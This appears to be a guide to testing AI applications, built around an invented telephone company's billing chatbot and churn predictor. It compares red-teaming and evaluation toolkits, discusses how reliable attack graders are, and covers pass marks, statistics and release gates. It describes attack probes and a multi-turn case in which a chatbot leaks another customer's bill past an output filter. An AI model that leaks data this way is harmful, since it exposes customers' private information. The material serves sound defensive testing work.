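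Government AI safety institutes have used Moonshot in a joint test of language models in several languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran the prompts and sent the results to the other institutes. Their annotators then judged whether each reply was acceptable and wrote down why they disagreed with the automatic grade. The invented company could divide the work the same way, with Moonshot running the test and a fluent speaker of each of its two languages checking the grades.

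### Other toolkits and the jobs they suit

Six other toolkits are common alternatives. The release dates in this table come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison based on the projects' public records rather than on tests of the tools.

| Toolkit | Maintainer | Most useful for | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning for many known weaknesses | Version 0.17.1, October |
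| PyRIT | Microsoft | Attacks that specialists design themselves | Version 1.1.0, September |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Tests and attacks after every change | Version 0.125.1, October |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Detailed tests of models and agents | Version 0.3.288, November |
| DeepEval | Confident AI | Adding graded replies to ordinary software tests | About 8 million downloads a month in July |
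| Ragas | Exploding Gradients | Scoring retrieval and the answers based on it | Researchers still using it in September |

garak works like the scanners that security teams use to look for known flaws in a network. Its "probes" send prompts designed to expose a particular weakness, and its "detectors" decide whether they succeeded. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories of probes, most with one to five probes each. The user starts a scan from the command line and gets a single web page of scores. The page doesn't show individual failures, but garak saves the replies in a separate file. NVIDIA uses garak on its own models before release. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, introduces it with the example of a team that has just launched an internal chatbot.

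Microsoft built PyRIT as a set of components that security professionals can combine into their own attacks, including ones that develop over several messages. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), it allowed Microsoft's red team to move from fully manual probing to automation-supported testing. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) objects that users must know which attacks suit which target and how to combine the components. As a result, they spend time building workflows instead of looking for weaknesses. The paper promotes a different approach, but its objection seems fair for a company like the invented one, which has no red team. The company's outside testers might still find PyRIT very useful.

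Promptfoo is easier for a product team to use. The team describes its prompts, application and tests in a configuration file, and Promptfoo displays the results in a grid for comparing models or versions side by side. It can also run attacks and produce a report on the weaknesses it finds.

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents at work. Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the toolkit open source and to continue supporting other developers' models. But a company that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's now relies on software owned by one of the competitors. There is no evidence that this has affected any results, and anyone can inspect the code. The company can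 still protect itself by choosing the graders and reading a sample of the replies. If OpenAI later neglects the open-source version, the licence allows others to copy the code and continue the work.

Inspect comes from a government institute that tests advanced models. Each test has a dataset, a "solver" (the steps that produce an answer) and a "scorer". The solver can be an agent that uses tools over many steps, and Inspect can run the agent's commands in an isolated container. It records each step in a log. The invented company doesn't need this log for refund questions, but if the chatbot could issue refunds, staff could use it to find the step at which a dishonest customer got the money.

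DeepEval and Ragas concentrate on answer quality. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) likens DeepEval to Pytest, a popular program for testing ordinary Python code. A developer can write a test that fails when a reply's score is too low, and run it with the rest of the company's software tests. Confident AI, which maintains DeepEval, also sells an online platform and publishes DeepTeam, a separate red-teaming toolkit. The company has seven or eight people, according to YesPress' *Confident AI wants to be the Pytest for large language models* (2026).

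Ragas scores retrieval and answers separately, often without needing an expected answer. Its metrics include context precision and context recall for the retrieved passages, and faithfulness and answer relevancy for the reply, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used Ragas. If the invented chatbot gives a wrong refund period, these scores may help show whether retrieval missed the right page or the model misread it. Ragas can also generate test questions from a company's documents. However, *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) points out that Ragas produces scores rather than verdicts and has no built-in way to send uncertain cases to a person.

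For its nightly refund test, the invented company could use Moonshot or Promptfoo. It might add a garak scan when it changes the language model, and run Ragas when wrong answers seem to come from retrieval. But adding tools makes the records harder to combine. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that several leading tools, including Inspect, save results in incompatible formats, and proposes a common one. The company should at least keep the prompts, replies and settings in its own file, so it can compare old and new results after switching toolkits.

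### Several toolkits on one telephone company's system

In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), Quentin Brabant of Orange, the French telephone company, tested metrics from four libraries on a system much like the invented chatbot. The system used GPT-3.5 to answer questions in French from 479 of the company's documents. Employees wrote 96 questions, including 15 that the documents couldn't answer, for which the right reply was something like "I don't know". Two colleagues then scored each reply from 1 (off topic) to 5 (correct, relevant and with the right amount of detail).

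Brabant measured the correlation between each metric's scores and the colleagues' average scores. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relationship. The two colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.85 with each other, which is roughly the most an automatic metric could achieve.

The faithfulness and hallucination metrics correlated only weakly with the human scores, which makes sense because they compare a reply with the retrieved passages, not with the expected answer. The metrics from Amazon's RAGChecker library correlated very strongly. METEOR, an older score that compares the reply's wording with that of the expected answer, also did surprisingly well.

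RAGChecker's "claim recall" had one of the best results, a correlation of close to 0.7 with the scores for the final replies, but this is suspicious because the metric is supposed to measure retrieval. Brabant thinks it may partly measure how easy each question is. A metric that measured only that would match human scores fairly well, because easy questions tend to get good replies. But it would be useless for comparing two chatbots, since both would get the same score. His experiment can't rule this out because it involved only one system.

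The study can therefore help a company reject metrics, but not choose the best one. The margins of error were also wide because there were only 96 questions, and Brabant did not set out to rank the libraries. He recommends including at least two systems in such a comparison. The invented company could grade replies from its current chatbot and from an older, weaker version, then keep only the metrics that give the current one a higher score.

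Another comparison comes from the team behind Deepchecks, a commercial competitor. *Deepchecks* (2026) compared the product with Ragas and LangSmith, another testing tool, using replies that people had already labelled. Neither rival gives an overall verdict on a reply, so the team combined each rival's metrics in whichever way gave the best results. That choice favoured the rivals, but a buyer should still repeat the comparison on its own replies.

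### Keeping or replacing the default graders

Ragas and DeepEval define "faithfulness" differently. According to *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), Ragas checks whether the source supports each claim, while DeepEval focuses on contradictions. If a company required a score of 85%, a reply with several claims that its refund policy doesn't mention could fail with Ragas and pass with DeepEval.

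The grader can matter even more in attack tests. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied garak in *When Scanners Lie*. About 82% of garak's built-in graders use fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. In one of the paper's examples, a keyword grader counts a refusal as a successful attack.

The team ran 25 categories of attack on three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They graded each reply twice, once with garak's default grader and once with Grok 4.1 as a judge model. They then calculated:

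disagreement rate = replies that the two graders label differently ÷ all replies

The rate was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from about 1% to 97%, so a company may need to replace only some of the graders. The choice of grader could raise or lower the reported share of successful attacks by up to 33%.

Comparing graders reply by reply is important because their totals can hide disagreement. If one grader flags ten of 100 replies as successful attacks and another flags ten different ones, both report a 10% success rate, but they disagree on 20% of the replies and don't agree on any of the successful attacks.

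Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the replies independently to estimate which grader was right. Replacing graders in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Accuracy here mostly means agreement with another language model, although the team also checked GPT-5.2's labels against human ones. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) had earlier compared four scanners and found that they could misclassify up to 37% of attacks. The versions it tested are now out of date, but misclassification evidently persists.

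A default grader is good enough for a first look. Before the hypothetical company reports an attack score to its compliance team, staff should label some replies from each category and replace any graders that do poorly against those labels. Better graders cost more to run, so the company can keep the cheaper rule-based ones where they work.

### Adopting a toolkit or building one

Building its own testing program gives a company complete control. A simple script that sends 200 questions and saves the replies might take a developer a day or two to write. The work grows when the company wants repeated runs, several graders, attack modules and readable reports, and someone has to maintain all of it.

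Most companies would do better to adopt a toolkit and write only the parts specific to their application. For the invented company, those parts are the connector, the refund questions and the refund rule. Writing the whole program in-house makes more sense for an unusual test, such as Changi General Hospital's comparison of medical recommendations with a guideline.

A listing in an official catalogue gives little help in choosing a toolkit. The OECD's *Project Moonshot* entry describes the toolkit's features but lists no use cases, and the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools in its catalogue. Agent Security Index suggests more practical questions for red-teaming tools, including whether a tool can attack the real application rather than the model alone, hold a long conversation, and run on every release.

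### Running tests locally or on a vendor's service

Running a toolkit on a company's own computers can keep prompts and replies private, which the AI Verify Foundation (2024) presents as one of Moonshot's advantages. But a local toolkit may still send data elsewhere. Moonshot's AILuminate test, for example, needs Together AI or OpenAI to grade the replies. According to Promptfoo's project page, prompts in its evaluations "never leave your machine", but the page also includes instructions for connecting to outside model providers, which have to receive the prompts.

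For the invented company, this matters most when it tests with old customer messages. If staff failed to remove a card number, the toolkit could send it to the judge model's provider. The company should list every outside service that a test uses, and either check its contracts with them or run the grader on its own computers. A local grader would also keep working if a provider withdrew the model.

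A vendor's service takes over more of the work, such as running attacks regularly and updating them. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms. Only one of them, Enkrypt AI, publishes its prices, which are $149 and $1,499 a month for its two standard paid plans. Three of the six, Enkrypt AI, SPLX and Dreadnode, announced within about a year that larger companies were buying them, so before signing a contract, the invented company should make sure that it can export its tests and results.

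### What the company still has to supply

Open-source toolkits don't include a company's own rules, such as its refund policy. Even if a toolkit can generate questions and answers from the company's documents, someone who knows the current policy has to approve the expected replies.

A toolkit also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA no credit for garak on a criterion about open-ended testing by outsiders, because garak collects more examples of known weaknesses and the criterion requires experts to look for new kinds of risk. That was not a criticism of garak as a scanner. Regular updates will add attacks after someone discovers them, but the invented company still needs people to try attacks that aren't in the toolkit, especially after it gives the chatbot new capabilities.

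Finally, a company still has to decide what score is good enough, even if the toolkit supplies grades. The AI Verify Foundation published a sample recipe for toxic language with an early version of Moonshot. Lower scores mean less toxicity, and the recipe gives an A for 0 to 19 and an E for 80 to 100. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, a chatbot that gave 19 toxic replies in 100 would get the top grade. The prompts are deliberately provocative, so the scale might be reasonable for comparing language models, but a telephone company would probably want a stricter one for its customer chatbot. Once the company has chosen its own thresholds, it can set them by editing a few numbers in the recipe.

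## Setting pass marks and deciding on release

Choosing a pass mark means deciding how often the company will accept a particular kind of harm. The invented company might tolerate two vague refund answers in a hundred, but it would not tolerate two replies in a hundred that revealed another customer's bill, so it can't use the same pass mark for both.

### Hard gates

Some requirements are hard gates, meaning that a single failure stops the release. IMDA recommends them for severe or irreversible harm, such as terrorist content or dangerous replies about self-harm. If the application fails any test prompt on these subjects, the team has to fix the fault and test again. The invented company needs a hard gate against revealing another customer's bill. Missing a legal minimum also stops a release, although the minimum may allow some failures. For example, a regulator might require a fraud detector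 to be 95% accurate.

Hard gates can discourage thorough testing. Suppose a chatbot leaks data in one of every 1,000 attempts to extract it. A test with 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding a leak, while a test with 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A team that wants to launch on time is better off with the smaller test, because it is less likely to find a leak that blocks the release. Whoever sets the hard gate should therefore also set the number of attempts.

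The team also shouldn't be able to keep rerunning a failed test until the chatbot passes. If a question causes a leak in one run out of three, the next run has a two-in-three chance of showing no leak, so a failure in any run has to count.

### Comparative pass marks

Most requirements have no obvious limit. IMDA suggests comparing the application with something that already exists:

| Compared with | Useful for | Weakness |
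|---|---|---|
| Staff who do the same work | Refund answers | A clerk's mistake reaches one customer, but a chatbot may repeat its mistake to everyone who asks |
| Similar applications | Public benchmarks | Most leaderboards rank models, not applications |
| The bare model | Safety prompts | The bare model has never seen the refund policy, so it can't set a standard for accuracy |
| The previous version | Almost any check | Small losses add up over several releases |

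Comparing an application with the bare model is worthwhile because building the application can weaken the model's safeguards. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding retrieval or changing the system instructions made models less safe.

A check that compares each release with the previous version also needs a fixed minimum score. If each release may score one point less than the last, a chatbot can lose five points in five releases without failing the check.

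### Setting the mark before the test

IMDA recommends setting pass marks before testing, so that people have to think about what they would accept and can't change the marks to suit the results. Goh and colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, are less strict. They doubt that anyone can say in general what is safe enough, and suggest using an application's first results as a baseline.

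That is reasonable for a new kind of application, but a team that sets the mark at its chatbot's latest score is guaranteed to pass. The invented company can avoid this by testing the chatbot on a small sample of questions, setting the mark, and then using different questions for the release decision.

A company may still have good reason to change a pass mark after the test. It might raise the mark if the failures are worse than expected, or lower it if they are trivial or if something outside the application limits the harm. Goh and colleagues give the example of making users log in, which discourages attacks. But if the team adds a safeguard inside the application, such as an output filter, it should keep the mark and rerun the test with the safeguard on.

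IMDA says that the company must base any change on evidence and document it. It also helps to ask whether the company would have accepted the same reason before it saw the score. People at the invented company would probably have accepted "Customers have to log in first" as a reason, but they would not have accepted "The launch is on Monday."

### The 95% default in Litmus

Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government agencies, combines a percentage pass mark with hard gates. According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers about security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. By default, 95% of answers must be safe to pass, though agencies can adjust this threshold. The reasoning is that most users are harmless and no application can resist every clever attack.

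On 1,600 prompts, a 95% pass mark allows 80 unsafe answers. If the four categories were the same size, a chatbot could fail 80 of its 400 political prompts, pass everything else and still meet the default pass mark. This is one reason to break scores down by category, as IMDA advises. Litmus also requires investigation and a fix for even a single case of harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens.

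Litmus grew out of tests of two public chatbots before their launch. The testers used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by applying attack templates to the basic set. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed problems early enough for the developers to deal with them. But they don't publish the scores, so outsiders can't judge whether 95% was a sensible level. GovTech Singapore's *Litmus* page, last updated in May 2025, still called the service a proof of concept.

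### How precise a score is

A test score is only an estimate of how the application would do on all the questions it might receive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for its precision:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of prompts)

95% interval = score ± 1.96 × standard error

For a score of 95% on 1,600 prompts, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the interval runs from about 94% to 96%. The Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula, is more accurate for small tests and for scores near 100%. It gives these results:

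| Prompts | Safe answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 400 | 380 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| 1,600 | 1,520 | 95% | 94% to 96% |

Quadrupling the number of prompts makes the confidence interval about half as wide. Even with 1,600 prompts, an application that is truly safe 95% of the time will miss a 95% pass mark in about half of its tests.

De Jesus (2026) describes a test from work by Langfuse, which makes software for testing and monitoring AI applications, with one of the world's five largest banks. The test ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 150 questions from FinanceBench, a benchmark about company finances. The pass mark for numerical accuracy was 85%, and the model failed with 81.3%. The interval for that score is roughly 74% to 87%, so the model's true accuracy could have been above the pass mark. Stopping to investigate was still sensible,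 because a wrong number sent to a client can be a reportable incident in finance.

*AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a way of testing AI agents, describes a gate that can deploy a version, block it, or send it to a person when the result is inconclusive or the tests cover too little of the agent's behaviour. The invented company could similarly compare the whole interval with the pass mark. It would release the chatbot if the interval lay above the mark, block it if the interval lay below, and ask a person to decide if the mark fell inside. To clear a 95% mark this way, the chatbot would need to score about 96% on a test of 1,600 prompts, or 100% on a test of 100.

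### Failures too rare to see

A perfect score doesn't rule out failures either. If an application fails at a certain rate, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for the failure rate gives about 3 ÷ n. So after 1,600 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.19% (3 ÷ 1,600). At that rate, a service with 10,000 similar conversations a day would have about 19 failures a day.

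The same equation shows how many cases a company needs for a given chance, or confidence, of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives:

| Failure rate | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,099 |

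The last figure contradicts a claim in Singapore's guidance. In a guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per risk category. IMDA repeats this in a footnote to the Starter Kit. Testing 10,000 prompts would produce one such failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is only 63%. Reaching 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. The claim would be correct for a failure rate of 0.1%, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

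The error strengthens Mohiuddin's main argument that companies can't find rare failures just by running more prompts. At two seconds a reply, 92,000 prompts would take more than two days for each risk. He recommends adding simulations, human review and red teaming to search where failures are more likely. Most of the pilot's testers used a few hundred cases, which gives a good chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a hundred conversations, but not one that happens once in a thousand.

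His example of a pass mark for simulations, one critical failure per 5,000 runs, is also imprecise, because a single failure in 5,000 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 900.

### Cases that are related or unusual

These formulas assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. GovTech's 33,600 harder prompts probably don't meet this condition, because they include 21 versions of each basic prompt, and a chatbot that refuses one version will often refuse the others.

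When questions come in related groups, a test is less precise than the number of questions suggests. Miller found that correcting for this made the standard error about three times as large for a benchmark with many questions on each passage of text, and nearly twice as large for one that translates the same questions into several languages. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as cutting the number of independent prompts to a ninth. If that applied to GovTech's set, the 33,600 prompts would give the same precision as about 3,700 independent ones.

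Many companies probably overlook how uncertain their evaluation results are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

The invented company has the same problem with its 600 refund replies, which come from asking only 200 questions three times each. It should average the three results for each question and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. Repeating questions makes the score more precise by averaging out the chatbot's random variation, but it can't make up for having too few questions.

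Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, just to get steadier test results. The company would then be testing a different version of the chatbot from the one its customers use. If steadier answers are better for customers too, the company can lower the temperature in both the test and the live service.

The formulas also assume that the test cases resemble real use, but most test sets deliberately include more difficult cases. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 5% of Litmus's hostile prompts won't give them to 5% of citizens, because few citizens attack it. Difficult cases make failures easier to find, but they make the score a poor estimate of how often failures will happen in real use.

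A company can correct for this if it knows how common each kind of case is. Suppose the invented chatbot correctly answers 99% of ordinary refund questions and 90% of those about disputed bills. If disputed bills make up a quarter of the test set, its average score is about 97%. If they make up only 3% of customers' real refund questions, it will answer about 99% of those questions correctly. The company should still report the 90% separately, because customers with disputed bills are most likely to suffer from a mistake.

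### Comparing two versions

Suppose the invented company runs the same 1,600 safety prompts on its live chatbot and on a new version. The live version passes 95% and the new one 93.75%. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the drop could easily look like chance. The individual results give a clearer answer:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Live version passes | 1,480 | 40 |
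| Live version fails | 20 | 60 |

The two versions get the same result on 1,540 prompts, which therefore say nothing about which is better. On the other 60, the new version fails 40 that used to pass and passes 20 that used to fail. If the versions were equally safe, these changes should split about evenly. The following number, known as a z-score, measures how uneven the split is:

z = (newly failing − newly passing) ÷ √(newly failing + newly passing) = 20 ÷ √60 ≈ 2.6

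A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the new version is probably less safe. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts would give a z of only 1.5, which most statisticians would not count as evidence of a difference. Miller calls the extra precision from pairing the results "free" because the company already has the data.

The company has to be more careful when it compares many versions, because one may look better or worse by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models, which make 15 pairs, on 1,497 shared questions, and recommended both pairing and correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% limit by that number. If the invented company had tried five new versions, the limit would be 1%,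 and a z of 2.6 would only just meet it.

A judge model's scores can also vary between runs on the same data. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that this variation was about 1% at Airbnb, while the improvements engineers hoped to measure were only 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were word-for-word identical, so Airbnb now stores the judge's score for each output and reuses it whenever the same output appears. Only outputs that differ can then affect the comparison. This makes the scores more consistent but not more accurate, because a wrong score is reused until someone corrects it.

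### Gates in the release pipeline

A release gate is the step in a release pipeline that compares the scores with the pass marks and decides whether the new version can go ahead. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives an unusually complete account of one, for a marketing assistant that was still in internal use. The gate ran whenever a developer merged a change into the main code. It measured five things:

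| Measure | Minimum | Automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | 80% | Below 56% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | 90% | Below 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers that cited a source when they needed one | 80% | Below 56% |
| Response time, for all but the slowest 5% of replies | Under 15 seconds | |

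The gate let a version go ahead if it met every minimum, held it for engineers to review if it narrowly missed one, and rejected it if it fell below 70% of any minimum.

In four weeks, the gate ran 38 times and rejected two versions, both at the start. Each had completed all of its tasks but cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. Without the citation measure, both would have passed. The other 36 versions met every minimum, so the engineers had no borderline cases to review.

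The account is good evidence that a gate can catch a serious fault that a single success rate would miss, but weaker evidence that these pass marks are well chosen. Earlier versions had completed 92% to 95% of their tasks, so a new one could do much worse and still reach 80%. An assistant that failed 30% of its safety tests would go to the engineers for review instead of being rejected automatically. The citation measure mainly checks that a source is present, so an irrelevant one could count.

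During those weeks, the test set grew from 59 questions to 133, partly because the team added the failures it found. The task completion rate started at 100% and later ranged from 91.5% to 100%. Maiorano attributes the drops to harder questions. A team that adds questions should therefore compare versions only on questions that both were given. A typical run took about seven minutes, so the team could test after every change.

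Airbnb uses gates for small corrections to its language models. According to Saberidokht, a correction must not make results worse in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check the outputs the system is least certain about. The correction then goes to a small share of the live service, and software restores the old version if something goes wrong. Airbnb also runs a small set of inputs through the whole production system before each release, because parts that work separately can fail together. The set includes common requests, unusual ones and cases from past incidents.

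Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash adjust the support chatbot and rerun simulated conversations until enough of them pass (InfoQ, 2026). This risks producing a chatbot that does well only in the simulations. DoorDash says that a 90% fall in false statements in its simulations carried over to real conversations, which suggests that it avoided the problem in that case. The invented company could guard against this risk by keeping some questions back until the final test.

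### Triggers, exceptions and records

A gate that runs only when developers change code would miss some important changes to the invented chatbot. The billing department can edit the refund policy without changing any code, and the model's developer can release an update. The company should run the gate after these changes too, and repeat some tests on a schedule after release.

A company also has to decide which failures block a release and which only produce a warning. Ordinary software teams often do this by severity. One of GovTech Singapore's quality targets is that a system should have no critical, high or medium reliability defects before it goes live. Under engineering guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, a failed required check blocks the change until someone fixes the problem. Too many blocking checks can be harmful, though, because staff whose releases are repeatedly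 stopped for trivial reasons will look for ways around the checks.

Some exceptions are sensible, because blocking a new version leaves the old one in service. If the live chatbot is giving customers the wrong refund period, a version that corrects this but refuses slightly too many questions would be an improvement. In the invented company, the head of compliance can grant an exception to an ordinary pass mark, but the product team can't. Each exception has a written reason and an end date. Nobody can grant an exception to a hard gate. If a new version fails a hard gate and the live version has the same fault, the company switches off the affected feature.

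The company can keep the record where developers already discuss changes. GovTech Singapore's *What is GitOps?* explains how a pull request, a page where a developer proposes a code change, can hold the test results, discussion and approvals. The invented company adds the versions of the chatbot, model, test set and grader, and any exception. It keeps the pass marks in a file in the same system, which records who lowers a mark and when.

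### A release decision for the billing chatbot

The invented company has built a new version of its chatbot that can look up a customer's bill and give her refund deadline as a date. The live version can only quote the 30-day rule. Before testing, compliance sets these requirements:

| Check | Cases | Requirement | If the chatbot misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice appears | 6 | No failures | Release stops, no exceptions |
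| Other customers' bills stay private | 300 | No failures | Release stops, no exceptions |
| Refund answers are correct | 240 | At least 235 | Release stops unless compliance grants an exception |
| Replies to safety prompts are safe | 800 | At least 95%, and no clear fall from the live version | Release stops unless compliance grants an exception |
| Replies mention unclaimed refunds | 60 | At least 48 | Warning |
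| Chatbot answers ordinary billing questions | 100 | At least 95 | Warning |

The company wants to be fairly sure that at least 95% of refund answers are correct. With 240 questions, the chatbot must answer at least 235 correctly to keep the lower end of the confidence interval above 95%. Sixty of the questions are about disputed bills, 30 in each language. Staff check all the refund grades themselves, which takes about four hours, so the company doesn't have to correct for the judge model's errors.

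The results arrive on a Tuesday:

| Check | Passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | 6 of 6 | Pass |
| Private bills | 299 of 300 | Fail |
| Refund answers | 236 of 240 | Pass |
| Safety prompts | 780 of 800 | Pass |
| Unclaimed refunds | 51 of 60 | Pass |
| Ordinary billing questions | 93 of 100 | Warning |

Overall, the chatbot passes 1,465 of 1,506 cases, or 97.3%. It fails 9 safety prompts that the live version passes and passes 12 that the live version fails, so there is no sign of a decline. The four wrong refund answers all leave out the date the 30 days start. The product manager accepts the warning about refused questions and promises to look into it within a month.

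In the failed privacy case, a made-up customer asks about her March bill, then her April bill, and then "the other one at this address". The chatbot tells her how much her flatmate owes. The output filter checked only for names and card numbers, so it let the amount through.

The product manager points out that the chatbot passed 99.7% of the privacy cases and that few customers would ask such a question. The head of compliance still stops the release, because the company had decided in advance that a single leak would block it and nothing suggests that this leak was harmless.

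A developer finds that the billing software lets the chatbot search by address. She changes it to return only the logged-in customer's bills, whatever the chatbot requests. The team reruns every test and adds 60 variations of the conversation that failed. This time there are no leaks in 360 attempts.

Even if those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be about one in 120, and the 60 variations are closely related. The head of compliance therefore asks a second developer to confirm that the billing software rejects requests for other accounts. He sends it such requests without using the chatbot, and it rejects them all. She approves the release on Friday and records the new restriction as her main reason.

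## Checks for predictive models such as churn predictors

The invented company's churn predictor doesn't need a judge model. The company can compare the scores with the departures three months later, so most checks are simple arithmetic. The main inconvenience is that the company can't yet know how accurate its last three months of scores were.

The company acts on the scores, which makes them harder to check. If a customer scores 0.71, gets a retention offer and stays, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the offer changed her mind. The company therefore picks 2,000 customers at random, 1,000 under 60 and 1,000 aged 60 or over, and sends them no offers, whatever they score. In this group, 420 customers score above the cut-off of 0.6, and 280 of them (67%) leave. Among similar customers who get an offer, 50% leave. If the offer causes nobody to leave, about 17 of every 100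 offers keep a customer, 50 go to people who leave anyway, and 33 go to people who would have stayed without one.

Without the no-offer group, the company would conclude that only half of its high scores were right. It might also retrain the predictor on customers who stayed because of a discount, as if they had never been likely to leave. The next version would give similar customers lower scores, and they would stop getting offers. The no-offer group costs money, though, because about 70 of those 420 customers would have stayed if the company had sent them an offer.

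### Ranking and calibration

Accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the skin cancer app, because only 350 of the 2,000 customers leave. A better measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer. Suppose two leavers score 0.71 and 0.45, and three stayers score 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12. The leaver scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

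The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a software error halved every score, the AUC would stay the same, but no customer would reach 0.6 and nobody would get an offer. The company therefore also checks calibration, meaning whether the predicted probabilities match what happens. It sorts the no-offer group into bands:

| Score | Customers | Average score | Expected to leave | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
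| Below 0.1 | 1,200 | 0.02 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 600 | 0.31 | 186 | 188 |
| Above 0.7 | 200 | 0.86 | 172 | 140 |

Predicted and actual churn match well in the first two bands, but the highest scores overestimate it. The model predicted that 86% of these customers would leave, and 70% did. This hardly affects who gets an offer, since 70% is still above the cut-off. It would matter if the company used the score to set the size of each customer's discount, because it would overspend on the customers with the highest scores.

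### Fairness between age groups

Across its whole customer base, the company sends offers to 24% of younger customers and 18% of older ones. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to help them spot discrimination in hiring. IMDA says a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias and warrants further investigation.

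A ratio below 80% is only a reason to investigate further. The rule was written for jobs, not phone discounts, and the 80% threshold is a convention. The rule also ignores sample size. If the company had looked at only 100 customers in each group, it would see a gap at least as large as 24% against 18% about 30% of the time by chance. With 1,000 in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. The ratio also depends on which outcome the company counts. If it counts customers who get no offer, the shares are 76% and 82%, and the ratio is 0.93, which looks harmless.

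Above all, even a ratio above 0.8 doesn't show whether the groups differ in a way that justifies the gap. Offer rates of 24% and 20% would pass, but among 500,000 older customers the gap would still amount to 20,000 offers.

To investigate, the company can use the no-offer group, where it knows who left:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left | 200 | 150 |
| Scored above the cut-off | 240 | 180 |
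| Leavers above the cut-off | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Stayers above the cut-off | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 850 (7%) |

In each group, the predictor finds 80% of the customers who leave. This percentage is its sensitivity, usually called the true positive rate in work on fairness, and by this measure the predictor treats the two groups equally. Older customers get fewer offers because fewer of them leave.

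The company could equalise the offers by lowering the cut-off for older customers until 240 of them qualified. If 15 of the extra 60 were leavers, the predictor would then find 90% of older leavers but still 80% of younger ones. It would pass the four-fifths rule but fail the check it had passed before, which compares the share of leavers found in each age group.

No amount of engineering removes this conflict while the groups leave at different rates. A formula that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows why:

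false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

Here p is the share of the group that leaves, precision is the share of high scorers who leave, and the false positive rate is the share of stayers who score above the cut-off. Both groups have a precision of 67% and a true positive rate of 80%. Since p is 20% for younger customers and 15% for older ones, their false positive rates must differ, and are 10% and 7% respectively. With different values of p, only a perfect predictor, or one that found no leavers, could have all three measures equal across the groups.

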